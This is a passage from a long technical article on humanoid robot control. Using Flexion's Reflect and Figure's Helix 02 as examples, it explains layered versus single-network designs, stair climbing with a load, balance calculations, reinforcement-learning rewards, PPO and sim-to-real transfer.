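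The FetchMan project gives some idea of how reliable a grasp learned this way can be. Its robot, a Unitree G1, learned in simulation to walk to an object and pick it up, first from examples and then by reinforcement learning. It succeeded in 73.3 percent of attempts in real scenes it had not seen before, according to Techno-Science's *Este robô aprendeu em 150 000 mundos virtuais antes de agir de verdade*. A 16-step mission would need a much higher success rate, or several tries at each grasp.

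### Unpacking the box and filling the drawer

Opening the parcel is probably the most delicate part of the errand. Flexion has not described how the robot did it or whether the box was taped. Chip.pl lists tool use among Reflect's abilities, but that doesn't mean the robot cut anything open. Even with loose flaps, the robot has to get its fingers under the cardboard, fold each flap far enough that it doesn't spring back, and avoid pushing the box off the table.

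The robot then has to take out the snacks, which may lie on top of one another with their edges hidden. The walls of the box limit the angle of the hand, and as the hand goes in, it blocks the head camera's view of the object. A soft bag changes shape under the fingers, so the contact points the robot chose from the image may no longer be there when it closes its hand.

Shiny packaging may well be among the objects that remain difficult to handle, though Rudin doesn't name them. Shen and colleagues note that a soda can's reflective surface makes the can's distance harder to estimate, and many snacks come in foil. If Flexion chose snacks that the robot could already handle, the errand would be a fair demonstration of the sequence but a weak test of grasping.

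The drawer is easier to move than a door because it slides in a straight line, although pulling at one corner can jam it. To fill it, the robot has to keep track of the space left inside, lower each item far enough before letting go, and leave nothing sticking up that would stop the drawer from closing. A robot can fix most mistakes here by picking the item up again, if it notices them.

### Helix 02 and the case for one network

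Figure AI took a different approach to this middle layer. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes one network, System 1, that receives all the robot's sensor readings and sets targets for all its joints, from the legs to individual fingers. Two kinds of sensor would help inside a box of snacks. Cameras in the palms still have a view when the hand blocks the head camera, and fingertip sensors respond to a force as small as the weight of three grams.

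In the four-minute dishwasher test, the robot closed a drawer with its hip and lifted the dishwasher door with its foot when its hands were full. The same ability would help a robot that reaches a door while holding a parcel in both arms, but it is hard to achieve with software that uses the legs only to move around.

Helix 02 also has layers, however. System 2, the network above System 1, corresponds fairly closely to Reflect's mission controller, and System 0, the network below System 1, corresponds fairly closely to Reflect's whole-body controller. The clearest differences are in the middle layer, where Figure has one network and Flexion has a VLA plus skills, and in the input that layer receives from above. System 2 sends latents, which are lists of numbers that the networks learn to use in training, whereas version 0 of Reflect sent words.

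Latents can carry details that a short phrase leaves out. A single middle network can also use all its inputs at once. If the fingertips detect that a plate is slipping, the same network can tighten the grip and shorten the next step. With separate skills, that information reaches the legs only if an engineer has provided a channel for it. Some information may still be lost because System 1 has to compress its images, but what gets through isn't limited to a fixed list of messages.

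The dishwasher demonstration is weak evidence. Error rates are missing, and The Decoder points out that the dishes were plastic and that it is unclear how the robot would cope with a different kitchen. Figure has also shown the robot taking one pill from an organiser and pushing exactly 5 millilitres from a syringe. These tasks require much finer movements than anything in Flexion's errand, but the evidence for them also comes from Figure's own videos.

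Other developers differ in how much of a robot's control they give to one model. At Boston Dynamics, a single policy turns images, body position and language into actions for the whole Atlas humanoid 30 times a second. π0.5, by Black, Brown and colleagues, falls between that design and Flexion's. It first generates a subtask in words, such as picking up a mitten, and then its action expert produces the movement.

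### The case for layers

Flexion argues that separate modules avoid "end-to-end monoliths" and that clean interfaces between them are easier to test. An engineer can give the motion layer the phrase "open the drawer" a thousand times without running a whole errand, or check a proposed path for collisions before the robot moves. Engineers can also use the messages between layers to help locate a failure. Shen and colleagues traced TiPToP's failures this way and found that most came from unstable grasps. The system observed the scene once and then moved without checking again, so the team knew what to improve next.

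A layered design also lets a company replace one layer and keep the others. This matters more to Flexion than to Figure, because Flexion wants its software to run on other companies' robots. A new robot has different motors and proportions, but the steps of the errand stay the same.

In practice the parts are less interchangeable than they look in a diagram. *LocoManiLab* (2026) describes a test system that connects policies to five different whole-body controllers on a Unitree G1. Each pairing needs an adapter, and the comparison of controllers used policies trained for each controller's own commands. Choosing the best part for every job may not improve results either. When *PLanAR* (2026) assigned different AI models to planning, detection and checking, the combination did not consistently beat one strong model that did everything.

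Running so many parts also has drawbacks. *VLMs are Native Action Models* (2026) lists extra engineering, delay, and the lack of a unified way to fine-tune the underlying models for continuous movement. Rudin says Flexion optimises for completing the whole task rather than for each capability separately. Reinforcement learning can train the mission controller this way, but Flexion hasn't said whether the result of a mission also trains the motion layer.

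### Measured comparisons

Nobody has published a test of Reflect against Helix 02, but several studies are relevant to the choice between them. The cleanest is probably *VLA-OS* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which compared ways of planning while keeping the network architecture and training data the same. Models with a separate planning level generally matched or beat the others, including at generalisation, but were slower to train and run. Plans tied to the image generally worked better than plans in words. These results support Flexion's use of layers but count against passing only phrases between them.

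In an outside team's tests, TiPToP matched or exceeded the success rate of the single-arm version of π0.5, in a similar or shorter time. That version of π0.5 is a VLA trained on 350 hours of demonstrations, while TiPToP had no robot training data of its own. The tests used robot arms fixed in place, so they provide little evidence about coordinating arms with legs.

For a robot that moves its whole body, planning commands for a trained controller seems to be much easier than planning every joint. In *Sumo* (2026), a planner that sent commands to a trained whole-body controller succeeded in at least 80 percent of trials on each of five object-moving tasks, while one that worked directly with the joints succeeded in at most 50 percent. Reflect and Helix 02 both have such a low-level controller, so the result doesn't favour either company.

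Hu and colleagues tested the disagreement more directly by comparing two systems on a Unitree G1, one that controls arms and legs separately and one that sets targets for all the joints together. Each result gives the average progress through a task and the average duration over five runs.

| Task | Arms and legs separate | All joints together |
|---|---|---|
| Placing a cola can | 67% in 37 seconds | 87% in 40 seconds |
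| Moving a cup to or from a shelf | 93% in 34 seconds | 80% in 42 seconds |
| Throwing a bottle into a pedal bin | Not possible | 85% in 30 seconds |

Separate control was slightly faster on both tasks it could do, although it took more than three times as many footsteps. Five runs are too few to draw firm conclusions from the differences in progress on the first two tasks. The pedal bin is stronger evidence, because the separate system had no command for pressing a pedal with a foot, and training could not have added one.

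The same team then tested a longer task, in which the robot collected fruit from two tables and put it on a high shelf. Their joint-control model reached 97.5 percent average progress, compared with 57.5 percent for Nvidia's GR00T N1.6 and 48.8 percent for Ψ0, which both use separate control. All three models had about the same amount of demonstration time, but they differed in their earlier training, so the gap can't be attributed to joint control alone. In Wei and colleagues' own tests, Ψ0 had beaten GR00T N1.6 by a wide margin. Developers tend to get the best results from the model they know best, which is a good reason to wait for outside tests of Reflect and Helix 02 as well.

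The layered design looks reasonable for the parcel errand because most of the steps come one after another, and few require a foot or a hip to do what a hand normally does. The main exception is the trip back, when the robot has to hold the parcel while walking and reaching for an elevator button. Whether the layers hurt Reflect's performance there depends on how much its whole-body controller can coordinate by itself.

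## Climbing stairs and keeping balance with a load

In version 0 of Reflect, the whole-body controller was a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. According to The Robot Report, Flexion claimed that the controller could carry out commands on all types of terrain. But six weeks later, Rudin explained on TWIML AI's podcast why locomotion is still far from solved.

With a good controller, the other layers don't need to account for the legs most of the time. Agility Robotics, an American maker of humanoids, described the ideal in The Robot Report as a robot that follows the hand movements the user wants and takes steps by itself when needed. With such a controller, Reflect's motion layer could move one hand towards the elevator button while the controller adjusted the legs to compensate for the parcel under the other arm.

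### From target angles to motor torque

Flexion has not published its controller's inputs, but most published controllers use similar inputs to one another. *STEP* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that climbs stairs with the Noetix E1, a humanoid with 23 joints. Every 20 milliseconds, the controller receives 77 numbers that give the target walking and turning speed, the body's tilt and rotation, each joint's angle and speed, and the controller's own previous output. It uses the last five sets of these numbers and a 16-by-24-pixel depth image that gives the distance to the ground ahead. It outputs 23 numbers, which the software converts into a target angle for each joint.

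A controller that also places the hands needs more input than a walking speed. In *End-to-End Language-Action Model for Humanoid Whole Body Control* (2026), the target movement includes the body's position and tilt, each joint's angle and speed, and the positions of the wrists and ankles. Reflect's controller probably accepts something similar, since version 0 could take several types of command.

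A simple rule then converts each target angle into torque, the turning force of the motor:

τ = Kp(q_target − q) − Kd q̇

Here τ is the torque, q_target the target angle set by the policy, q the joint's actual angle and q̇ its speed. The first term acts like a spring with stiffness Kp, pulling the joint towards its target. The second term resists movement in proportion to speed, which keeps the joint from overshooting, and Kd sets the strength of that resistance.

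The Unitree G1 in *End-to-End Language-Action Model* has 29 joints. Its policy sets new targets 50 times a second and the rule runs 200 times a second, so the motors get four updates for each set of targets. Flexion's settings may be different, since they vary between teams even on the same robot. *From Generated Human Videos to Physically Plausible Robot Trajectories* (2025) ran the rule 500 times a second, with Unitree's default values of 300 for Kp and 6 for Kd at the knee. With those values, if the knee is 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) short of its target and turning towards it at 1 radian per second, the torque is 300 × 0.1 − 6 × 1 = 24 newton-metres.

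Under this rule, a joint at rest gets torque only if it is away from its target, so a loaded arm always sags a little. A 3.5 kg box held 30 centimetres in front of the shoulders puts about 5 newton-metres on each of them. With Unitree's default Kp of 100 for the upper body, the shoulders settle about 3 degrees below their targets and the hands drop about 1.5 centimetres. The policy can correct this by setting higher targets. The difference between the target and actual joint angles is also a good clue to the load's weight, which none of the inputs described above gives.

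### One step down

The robot most likely walked down the stairs during the errand. As it approaches the first edge, the depth image shows a sudden increase in distance where the floor drops to the next tread. The policy must place the foot far enough forward for the heel to clear that edge, but not so far that the toes hang over the next one. The robot in *CReF* (2026) climbed stairs with treads 26 centimetres deep, which would leave a 20-centimetre foot only 6 centimetres to spare.

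The supporting leg's knee bends to lower the body while the other foot reaches for the tread. If the foot lands earlier than expected, that leg's joints stop short of their targets, and the policy can adjust its next targets in response. The robot then moves its weight over the front foot. The back foot can leave its step safely only once the front foot carries nearly all the weight, and it has to swing forward without catching its heel on the edge.

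If the front foot slips, the joint readings move away from their targets and the body begins to tilt. The policy might respond by bending the knee to lower the body, moving the arms or putting the other foot down early. Nobody has to program these stages separately, because they are an observer's description of the movement that the policy's outputs produce. A policy running at 50 Hz outputs 50 sets of target angles per stair if the robot climbs one stair per second.

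Going up differs mainly because the foot has to rise above an edge before it can move forward. In simulation, at the harder of two difficulty levels, Lyu and colleagues' controller completed 90.9 percent of attempts going up and 95.5 percent going down. On physical stairs with 20-centimetre steps, it succeeded in all 20 attempts.

### Seeing the stairs past the box

Robots can climb stairs without seeing them. In *Blind Bipedal Stair Traversal via Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Siekmann, Green and colleagues had the two-legged robot Cassie cross a variety of real stairs using only its sense of its own joints and movement. Lyu and colleagues' robot also walked backwards up and down 15-centimetre steps that its camera could not see, in all 20 attempts. In the attempt they illustrate, its foot hit a step at the start, then cleared the rest.

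A normal staircase is regular, so a robot can infer a lot about the remaining steps from one collision. Vision matters far more on less regular ground. When Lyu and colleagues froze the depth image in simulation, the robot still climbed the stairs every time and completed 84.5 percent of the descents, but it failed every time on gaps and stepping stones. The descents were probably harder because a foot that misses the edge on the way down has nothing to bump into. A robot with a parcel in its arms also has less freedom to catch itself after a collision, so "stairs need vision" is a reasonable rule for Flexion's purposes, even if it isn't strictly true.

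Rudin told TWIML AI that camera input adds noise and makes it much harder to move a policy from simulation to a real robot. When images arrived just 20 milliseconds late, a version of the STEP controller without its extra prediction training completed 61 percent of simulated descents, compared with 98.7 percent for the full version. Reflections can also leave large holes in a depth image, which is a concern in an office with polished floors and metal elevator doors. *CReF* reports stable walking with such holes but says they may still affect the robot's movement.

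A box carried in front of the chest can hide the ground ahead of the robot. Suppose the camera is 1.2 metres above the floor, and the top far edge of the box is 90 centimetres high and 45 centimetres in front of the camera. On level ground, the box hides everything up to 1.8 metres ahead. On stairs with 15-centimetre rises and 30-centimetre treads, it hides about the next metre on the way up, or roughly three steps. On the way down it hides about seven metres, because the stairs slope down almost as steeply as the line of sight over the box. That is longer than most flights of stairs, so the robot would have to descend from memory or by feel.

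One solution is to mount the camera lower. Lyu and colleagues put theirs on the base of the robot's body, angled steeply downwards, where a box at chest height would block much less of the view. Flexion's modified Unitree may have something similar. The robot could also remember the steps it saw before the box hid them, although Lyu and colleagues leave this kind of memory to future work.

The instructed route avoided most of this difficulty because the robot took the elevator while carrying the parcel. It still had to cross the small gap at the elevator door, probably without seeing the gap clearly. Chip.pl lists climbing stairs with a load among Reflect's abilities, but the errand is weak evidence for that claim.

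### The weight of the parcel

A robot standing still stays upright as long as its centre of mass is above the area its feet cover. A load moves that centre. If a 35 kg robot holds a 3.5 kg box 0.3 metres ahead of its own centre of mass, the combined centre moves forward by

(3.5 × 0.3) / (35 + 3.5) = 0.027 metres

or about 2.7 centimetres. With a foot 20 centimetres long and the robot's weight originally over the middle of it, there are 10 centimetres between the centre of mass and the toes. The heaviest parcel in Flexion's range therefore uses up about a quarter of the margin. The lightest, at 100 grams, moves the centre by less than a millimetre.

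The robot can cancel the shift by leaning back about 2 degrees, so standing with the box should be easy. Walking is harder, because slowing down also puts more load on the toes. If the centre of mass is 70 centimetres high, slowing by half a metre per second each second moves the point where the ground supports the robot forward by another 3.6 centimetres. The box and the slowing together use more than 6 of the 10 centimetres available. On a stair where the toes hang 5 centimetres over the edge, the support point would have to be beyond the edge, so the robot would need to take another step to avoid falling.

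Humanoids can climb with a load, at least when the movement suits the situation. Pictures in *MotionDisco* (2026) show one climbing onto a table while moving a box, with its hands on the table for support. A person carrying a parcel upstairs would use a handrail for similar support, but a robot that needs both hands for the box can't.

### More than 100 stair traversals

Flexion has reportedly claimed that its robot completed more than 100 stair traversals in a row. Rudin's column and eWeek's article on the launch both include the 38 and 90 percent results but not this number, so it is best treated as unconfirmed.

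If the result is accurate, its value depends on what Flexion counted as a traversal. In *CReF*, one trial on indoor stairs is a complete trip up and down. If Flexion counted single steps instead, the result would be less remarkable. The robot in *FastStair* (2026) climbed 33 steps in 12 seconds, so three such climbs would count as 99 traversals.

Climbing 100 whole flights without a failure would be more than most published tests report. It would suggest that the robot fails on fewer than about 3 percent of flights, provided Flexion chose the 100 attempts in advance. A robot that fails on 2 percent of flights still has a 13 percent chance of completing 100 in a row, so a company that kept trying would probably get such a streak eventually. The claim also needs details of the stairs and the load, because 100 trips on the same office staircase with empty hands would be good evidence for the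 errand but little evidence of how the robot would perform in a different building.

### Controllers that follow many movements

Stair controllers such as STEP take a walking speed as input, and the policy controls the rest of the body. Reflect's controller also has to follow arm and body movements that may not have been in its training. Other researchers have concentrated on this ability. In *SONIC*, Luo, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained a controller at Nvidia to imitate 611 hours of recorded human movement on a simulated G1. They compared it with two earlier controllers, BeyondMimic and Any2Track, on movements that were not in its training data. The last column uses PHUMA, a public collection that includes movements taken from videos.

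| Controller | New types of movement | New recordings of familiar types | PHUMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SONIC | 98.5% | 99.2% | 97.2% |
| BeyondMimic | 82.0% | 85.4% | 73.8% |
| Any2Track | 61.6% | 69.4% | 78.5% |

The three controllers had different training data, so much of SONIC's lead may come from having more of it, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge. On the physical robot, SONIC completed 123 of 124 movements.

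These percentages don't transfer to stairs. An attempt counted as a failure only if the height of the robot's body or of an extremity was off by more than 25 centimetres, which is more than the height of a typical step. The average error at the feet was 5.4 centimetres on the real robot and 2.9 in simulation. The real robot's error is harmless on a flat floor but would use up nearly all the spare room on a 26-centimetre tread. Luo and colleagues had also removed stair climbing from the training data.

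Work from 2026 uses other definitions of success, so the controllers are hard to rank. In *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* (2026), a movement fails if any selected body part strays too far from its intended place in the room, so a robot that copies every pose but drifts sideways can fail. *Bionic Human-Motion Style Transfer for Physically Executable Whole-Body Control of Humanoid Robots* (2026) counts falls, safety shutdowns and loss of the intended movement as failures. Its G1 completed 120 of 125 trials, and tracking became harder when the upper body swayed more. A heavy box would probably also make tracking harder.

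Pushes are a more direct test of balance. *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?* (2026) describes pushing and dragging a G1 while it repeated recorded movements, and the robot stayed upright or recovered. It could also squat on a soft mattress, a surface absent from its training, but it would have needed more training to walk there stably, which is a more modest result than "all terrain types".

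*Generate, Track, Improve* (2026) comes closer to combining the two abilities. Its controller uses depth images and lets the robot walk, run and jump onto boxes. Outdoors, the robot climbed 15 steps in a row. It slows down by itself as it approaches difficult ground. In some tests it reached the stairs at up to 2 metres per second, much faster than a parcel delivery requires. But it did all of this without carrying anything in its hands.

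The nearest published equivalent of the trip back with the parcel may be one of SONIC's tests with a vision-language-action model. The robot picked up a drill, put it in a box and carried the box to a shelf with both hands, succeeding in 7 of 10 attempts. In other tasks, Luo and colleagues compared two ways for the model to send movements to the controller. The robot threw a can into a pedal bin in 6 of 10 attempts when the model sent compact codes that the controller had learned in training, but never succeeded when it sent explicit body poses. So a reliable controller still depends heavily on the form of its instructions, and Flexion has not disclosed what form its own model sends to the controller.

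### The software between the layers

eWeek lists the runtime layer's jobs but not how it does them, so published systems are again the best guide.

As with Ψ0, the robot in *End-to-End Language-Action Model* keeps moving while the model computes its next actions. When these arrive, the communication software discards any whose time has passed. Computing takes 26 milliseconds and there is one action every 20 milliseconds, so the software drops the first two. Otherwise the robot would begin each new movement with actions meant for an earlier moment.

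Engineers need logs to trace a failure to one layer, and the joint data take up little space. Logging a controller's 77 inputs at 50 Hz would produce fewer than a million numbers in a four-minute errand. Camera images would take up far more space.

Process isolation matters most for balance. If the mission controller crashes on the stairs, the whole-body controller has to keep running, or the robot will fall before anyone can restart the program. The runtime layer also needs a rule for what to do when new targets stop arriving. Repeating the last target is fine if the robot is standing at a shelf but dangerous if that target was to walk forwards.

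Safety checks can catch bad commands before they reach the motors. Lyu and colleagues limit the size of the policy's outputs, and SONIC filters out unrealistic commands, such as sudden changes of speed. *Behavior Foundations for Quadruped Robots* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a fuller system for four-legged robots, which switches smoothly between policies and helps the robot recover from disturbances. It uses the same interface for simulated and real robots, so engineers can test the whole system in simulation before running it on a real robot. Flexion has not published a list of its own checks.

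### When something fails

A wheeled robot can usually stop safely by cutting power to its motors, but a humanoid would collapse. Freezing its joints may not keep it upright either. If a 35 kg robot has its centre of mass 70 centimetres above its ankles, each degree of lean adds about 4.2 newton-metres of torque tipping it further. With Unitree's default ankle setting, the two ankles together resist with only about 1.4 newton-metres per degree. The robot therefore needs a working balance policy even to stand still.

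A safer option is to get closer to the ground first. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Agility's latest humanoid drops to its knees when a person comes round the corner. Kneeling would suit a corridor or an elevator, but a stair tread has little room for it, and a robot holding a parcel can't easily put its hands out. If a fault occurs in the upper layers halfway down a flight, the best response may be to finish the current step and stand still with both feet on the stairs.

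Researchers often avoid the balance problem by attaching the robot to an overhead frame, as in *From Generated Human Videos to Physically Plausible Robot Trajectories*. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that SONIC lacks a formal treatment of safety and may lose balance in very dynamic movements.

Very little is public about Reflect's safeguards. Neither Rudin's column nor eWeek's article describes an emergency stop, a controlled way of falling or a way of getting up again, so it is unclear what the robot would do if its whole-body controller failed on the stairs.

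## Training in simulation and moving to a real robot

Flexion trains its robots in simulation wherever it can, because falls there do no damage. It uses tools and methods that its founders helped develop at ETH Zurich and Nvidia.

### Thousands of robots at once

Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) describe the basic training loop in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They simulated 4,096 copies of ANYmal, a Swiss four-legged robot, with one policy controlling them all. Every 20 milliseconds of simulated time, the policy received each copy's joint angles, its movement and the height of the ground around it, and set new target angles for its joints. The simulator then calculated how each copy moved and what reward it earned. After 24 of these steps, the learning algorithm used all 98,304 results to update the policy, and the copies carried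 on with the new version.

The full run of 1,500 updates took less than 20 minutes on one graphics card. Each copy of the robot got 12 minutes of simulated practice, for a total of 34 days across all copies.

Simulating more robots at once doesn't always improve training. When the amount of data per update is fixed, adding robots leaves fewer steps for each, and the algorithm performed poorly when each robot contributed less than about half a second of data. The best trade-off was between 2,048 and 4,096 robots.

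A simulated copy of the robot restarts when it falls or after 20 seconds. If it is still walking at 20 seconds, the software adds an estimate of the reward it would have gone on to earn, because the time limit, unlike a fall, doesn't result from the robot's actions. This correction raised the total reward by 10 to 20 percent.

The difficulty of the terrain adjusts separately for each robot. Stair steps are 5 centimetres high at the easiest level and 20 at the hardest. A robot that walks off the edge of its 8-metre square moves up a level, and one that covers less than half the distance it should have moves down. Robots that complete the top level go back to a random one, so that the policy keeps its ability to handle easier terrain. After 500 updates, the policy could go down stairs but needed more training on climbing them. After 1,000 updates, robots had reached the hardest level on every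 type of terrain.

### A reward for climbing stairs

Developers have to express good walking as a number. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *FlashSAC*, trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to climb stairs without cameras, using a reward with more than 20 terms. A simplified version with five of them is

r = 1.5 exp(−‖v* − v‖² / 0.25) − 2s − 0.25d − 0.01‖aₜ − aₜ₋₁‖² − 200f

Here v* is the velocity the robot should have and v is its actual velocity, both in the horizontal plane. The term s is 1 if a foot is pushing sideways against something, as when a toe hits the front of a step, and 0 otherwise. The term d is the speed at which the feet slide along the ground. The change in the policy's output since the previous time step is aₜ − aₜ₋₁, so this term discourages jerky movement. The term f is 1 if the robot falls.

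Suppose the robot should climb at 0.5 metres per second but manages only 0.3. The first term is then 1.5 × exp(−0.04 / 0.25), or about 1.28. If a toe hits a step, the total drops to −0.72. The penalty for a fall cancels the reward from 2.7 seconds of climbing at the target speed.

A robot that stands at the foot of the stairs still gets 0.55 from the first term, more than a third of the maximum, with little risk of a fall, so training could produce a policy that just stands there. The full reward has other terms that discourage this. The weights that Kim and colleagues chose for their own algorithm also make the speed term much stricter, so that standing still gets only 0.04 out of 2.

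Even a carefully designed reward often produces unwanted behavior. Rudin and colleagues got policies that dragged a leg or held the body too high or too low, and had to adjust the reward weights before using a policy on the real robot. With the same method, the two-legged robot Cassie walked only after they added a reward for standing on one foot. Flexion has not published the reward for its whole-body controller.

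### The PPO algorithm

Most teams turn these rewards into a better policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which researchers at OpenAI published in 2017. It builds on the same policy gradient that can train a mission controller, but limits how far the policy can move in one update. PPO maximises

L(θ) = E[ min( ρₜAₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aₜ ) ]

where

ρₜ = π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) / π(aₜ | sₜ; θ_old)

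θ_old denotes the weights of the policy that collected the data, and θ denotes the weights the algorithm is now adjusting. π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) is the probability that the policy picks action aₜ when its sensor readings are sₜ. The ratio ρₜ therefore measures how much more likely the action has become during the update, and it starts at 1. Aₜ, the advantage, is how much better the action turned out than predicted by the critic, a second network that learns to predict future reward. With the limit ε at its usual value of 0.2, "clip" replaces any ratio below 0.8 with 0.8 and any ratio above 1.2 with 1.2. E is the average over all collected steps.

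Suppose lifting a foot higher turned out well, with an advantage of 2. Making that action 20 percent more likely raises its contribution from 2 to 2.4, but increasing its probability beyond that doesn't raise the contribution further. The robots have to try the new policy before training can make the action even more likely.

The "min" matters for bad actions. Suppose an action with an advantage of −2 has become 50 percent likelier as a side effect of other changes. The unclipped value is −3 and the clipped value is −2.4. PPO uses the lower value, −3, so it can still gain by making the action less likely again.

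The limit is necessary because PPO uses the same data several times. Rudin and colleagues divided each batch into four parts and went through it five times, so they adjusted the policy 20 times using the same half-second of walking. Without a limit, the policy could change so much that the data would no longer reflect its behaviour well.

PPO also gives less weight to later rewards. With a typical discount of 0.99 per step, a reward one second away keeps 61 percent of its weight, and one five seconds away keeps 8 percent. This suits balance, where most mistakes have consequences almost immediately. A reward at the end of a four-minute errand would count for almost nothing, which is probably one reason to train the mission controller separately.

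### From Isaac Gym to parkour

Earlier four-legged robots had needed 12 to 120 hours of training to walk on difficult terrain. Rudin's 20-minute run depended on a new simulator. Older simulators calculated the physics on a computer's main processor and trained the network on a graphics card, and copying data between the two was slow. Makoviychuk, Wawrzyniak and colleagues (2021), including Hoeller and Rudin, ran both steps on the graphics card in *Isaac Gym*, which made training 100 to 1,000 times faster.

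In simulation, the policy climbed 20-centimetre steps almost every time. The real ANYmal also walked up and down stairs, but its laser scanner produced an imperfect map of the ground, so the team limited it to 0.6 metres per second.

Two years later, Flexion's future founders had the robot climbing onto boxes up to a metre high and jumping gaps up to a metre wide. In *ANYmal Parkour*, Hoeller, Rudin and colleagues (2023) trained five separate skills: walking, jumping, climbing up, climbing down and crouching. Another policy chose which skill to use and sent it commands. All the training took place in simulation, and the real robot crossed obstacle courses at up to 2 metres per second. The selecting policy also used skills in ways the team hadn't planned. For example, it used the jumping skill to turn on the spot in narrow places, because that skill had learned to turn on small boxes.

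This design looks a lot like a small version of Reflect, with one model on top calling skills below it, but it did not scale well. When Rudin, He and colleagues increased the number of skills from five to nine in *Parkour in the wild* (2025), the policy that selected skills stopped using some of them completely. It also couldn't blend two skills, so it always failed on an obstacle that required jumping and climbing at once.

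The team solved this by merging all nine skills into one network. The new policy controlled the simulated robots while the specialist for each terrain supplied the correct action at every step. The policy was therefore also trained on situations that its own mistakes led to, which avoids the main weakness of copying only good runs. The team then trained the merged policy further with reinforcement learning, adding new terrain. The table gives some of the success rates in simulation.

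| Terrain | Best specialist | After copying | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crouching under tables | 99.4% | 78.9% | 100.0% |
| Stepping stones | 98.8% | 73.0% | 98.8% |
| Mixed obstacle course | 18.6% | 5.8% | 98.5% |
| Climbing down onto stones (not in training) | 17.8% | 11.3% | 54.4% |

Reflect's mission controller also improved a great deal when Flexion added reinforcement learning to copying. In the parkour work, reinforcement learning helped partly because the specialists had a nearly perfect map of the terrain, while the merged policy had only camera images and couldn't always tell which specialist to copy. With reinforcement learning, the merged policy learned to stop further from a box and tilt its body until the top came into view, which none of the specialists had needed to do.

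The result in the last row improved to 92.4 percent when the team added that terrain to the training, although the terrain made up only 3 percent of the new data. Performance on the other terrains hardly changed. If Flexion's skills behave the same way, the company could add a new skill without ruining the existing ones.

Reflect won't necessarily fail the way the selecting policy did. That policy had to learn what each skill was for by trial and error, while a vision-language model can largely infer when to use a skill from a name like "open the door".

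### Faster algorithms and fuller simulators

Much of this early work is now out of date. Nvidia has replaced Isaac Gym with *Isaac Lab* (2025), which adds realistic camera images, cloth and other soft objects, and more detailed models of motors.

FlashSAC is a faster alternative to PPO for training humanoids. PPO discards its data after each update, which is workable for a robot with 12 joints but wasteful for a G1 with 29. FlashSAC instead keeps up to 10 million past steps and learns from random samples of them. It also uses a larger network and updates it less often. Kim and colleagues report that a real G1 could walk on flat ground after about 20 minutes of training with FlashSAC, compared with 3 hours with PPO, and climb real 15-centimetre steps after about 4 hours, compared with nearly 20.

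It is unclear whether both algorithms used the same reward weights in this comparison. The published version of *FlashSAC* states that they did, but the appendix to an earlier version lists different weights for each, chosen to make both work on the real robot. Even so, a fivefold difference is probably too large for the weights alone to explain.

Speed may no longer be the main problem, though. Zhao, Cathomen and colleagues (2026), in *AGILE*, argue that many real robots are held back by the lack of a consistent process for checking the simulated setup and for training, testing and deployment. He (2026), in *Scalable Sim-to-Real Learning for General-Purpose Humanoid Skills*, similarly argues for treating all these steps as one problem. That would favour a company like Flexion, which develops the whole stack, over a team with one good algorithm.

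### Why a simulated policy fails on a real robot

A policy trained for days in one simulation adapts to that simulation's exact details, including the wrong ones. Friction is a common example. A joint's gears resist starting to move more than they resist continuing, and the amount varies between robots. With the G1 shoulder setting in *FlashSAC*, a joint that needs 1 newton-metre to start moving can stay about 4 degrees away from its target. With a 50-centimetre arm, the hand would be 3.5 centimetres off, enough to miss an elevator button.

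Cameras cause a different kind of error. A simulator can calculate the exact distance to every surface, but a real depth camera has trouble with reflections, delivers images late, and misses measurements at the edges of objects and at very short range.

Contact is even harder to simulate accurately. Simulators usually treat objects as perfectly rigid, but shoe soles, carpet and cardboard all give a little. *Isaac Lab* can simulate soft objects, but its model of a touch sensor approximates softness with a spring and a damper instead of calculating how the surface changes shape. That approximation may be good enough for a foot on a stair, but a bag of snacks is much harder to model.

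Motors also react late, because commands take time to travel and process. Suppose a robot is climbing stairs and its knee is bending at 4 radians per second as the toe passes the edge of a step. In the simulator, the motor follows each new target immediately. On the real robot, the command arrives 20 milliseconds late, so the knee is

4 × 0.02 = 0.08 radians

or about 4.6 degrees behind. If the foot is 30 centimetres from the knee, it can be 0.3 × 0.08 = 0.024 metres too low, or 2.4 centimetres. A policy that clears the edge by 2 centimetres, because lifting the foot higher uses more energy, would never trip in simulation but could trip on every real step.

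### Varying the simulator and correcting it

One remedy is domain randomisation, or changing the simulator's settings at random during training. In the knee example, developers could give each simulated robot a delay between 0 and 30 milliseconds. With the policy's 2 centimetres of clearance, the 44 percent of robots with delays above 16.7 milliseconds would trip. The penalties would push the policy towards a clearance of about 3.6 centimetres, which is safe for the whole range.

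For their 2021 walking policy, Rudin and colleagues varied the friction of the ground between 0.5 and 1.25 and added noise to the sensor readings, including up to 10 centimetres on terrain heights. They also shoved the simulated robots every 10 seconds, changing their speed by up to 1 metre per second. On its real robots, Figure AI adds fast feedback from the joints to correct the motors' torque.

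Camera images need more elaborate treatment. In their parkour work, Rudin and colleagues deliberately damaged the simulated images by removing or shuffling pixels near edges, cutting out slowly changing holes, deleting a strip on the left and blurring the result. They also blurred the real images to make them resemble the simulated ones, and varied each camera's delay during training. The robot could then cope with tall grass, reflections and direct sunlight.

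All this variation has drawbacks. A policy that has to work for every delay makes the robot lift its feet higher than most robots need to, and one trained on blurred images can't detect fine detail. The parkour robot often stumbled against obstacles before getting over them, and the team suggests reducing the noise to improve its precision.

The other remedy is to measure the real robot and correct the simulator, which Rudin calls "real-to-sim", according to TWIML AI. If engineers find that the knee's delay is always between 18 and 22 milliseconds, they can train with that range alone. The foot's position then varies by only half a centimetre, and the policy can learn to start lifting a little earlier. *Isaac Lab* can reproduce the delay by holding back commands for a chosen number of simulation steps. For motors too complicated for a simple formula, it can use a neural network trained on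 measurements from the hardware. Rudin and colleagues used such a network for ANYmal's motors in 2021.

A policy can also infer some of the measurements from a short history of sensor readings, which the policy in *FlashSAC* received. If the knee has responded late for the past few steps, the policy can allow for the delay on the next one, even if nobody measured it.

### Practising in a copy of the office

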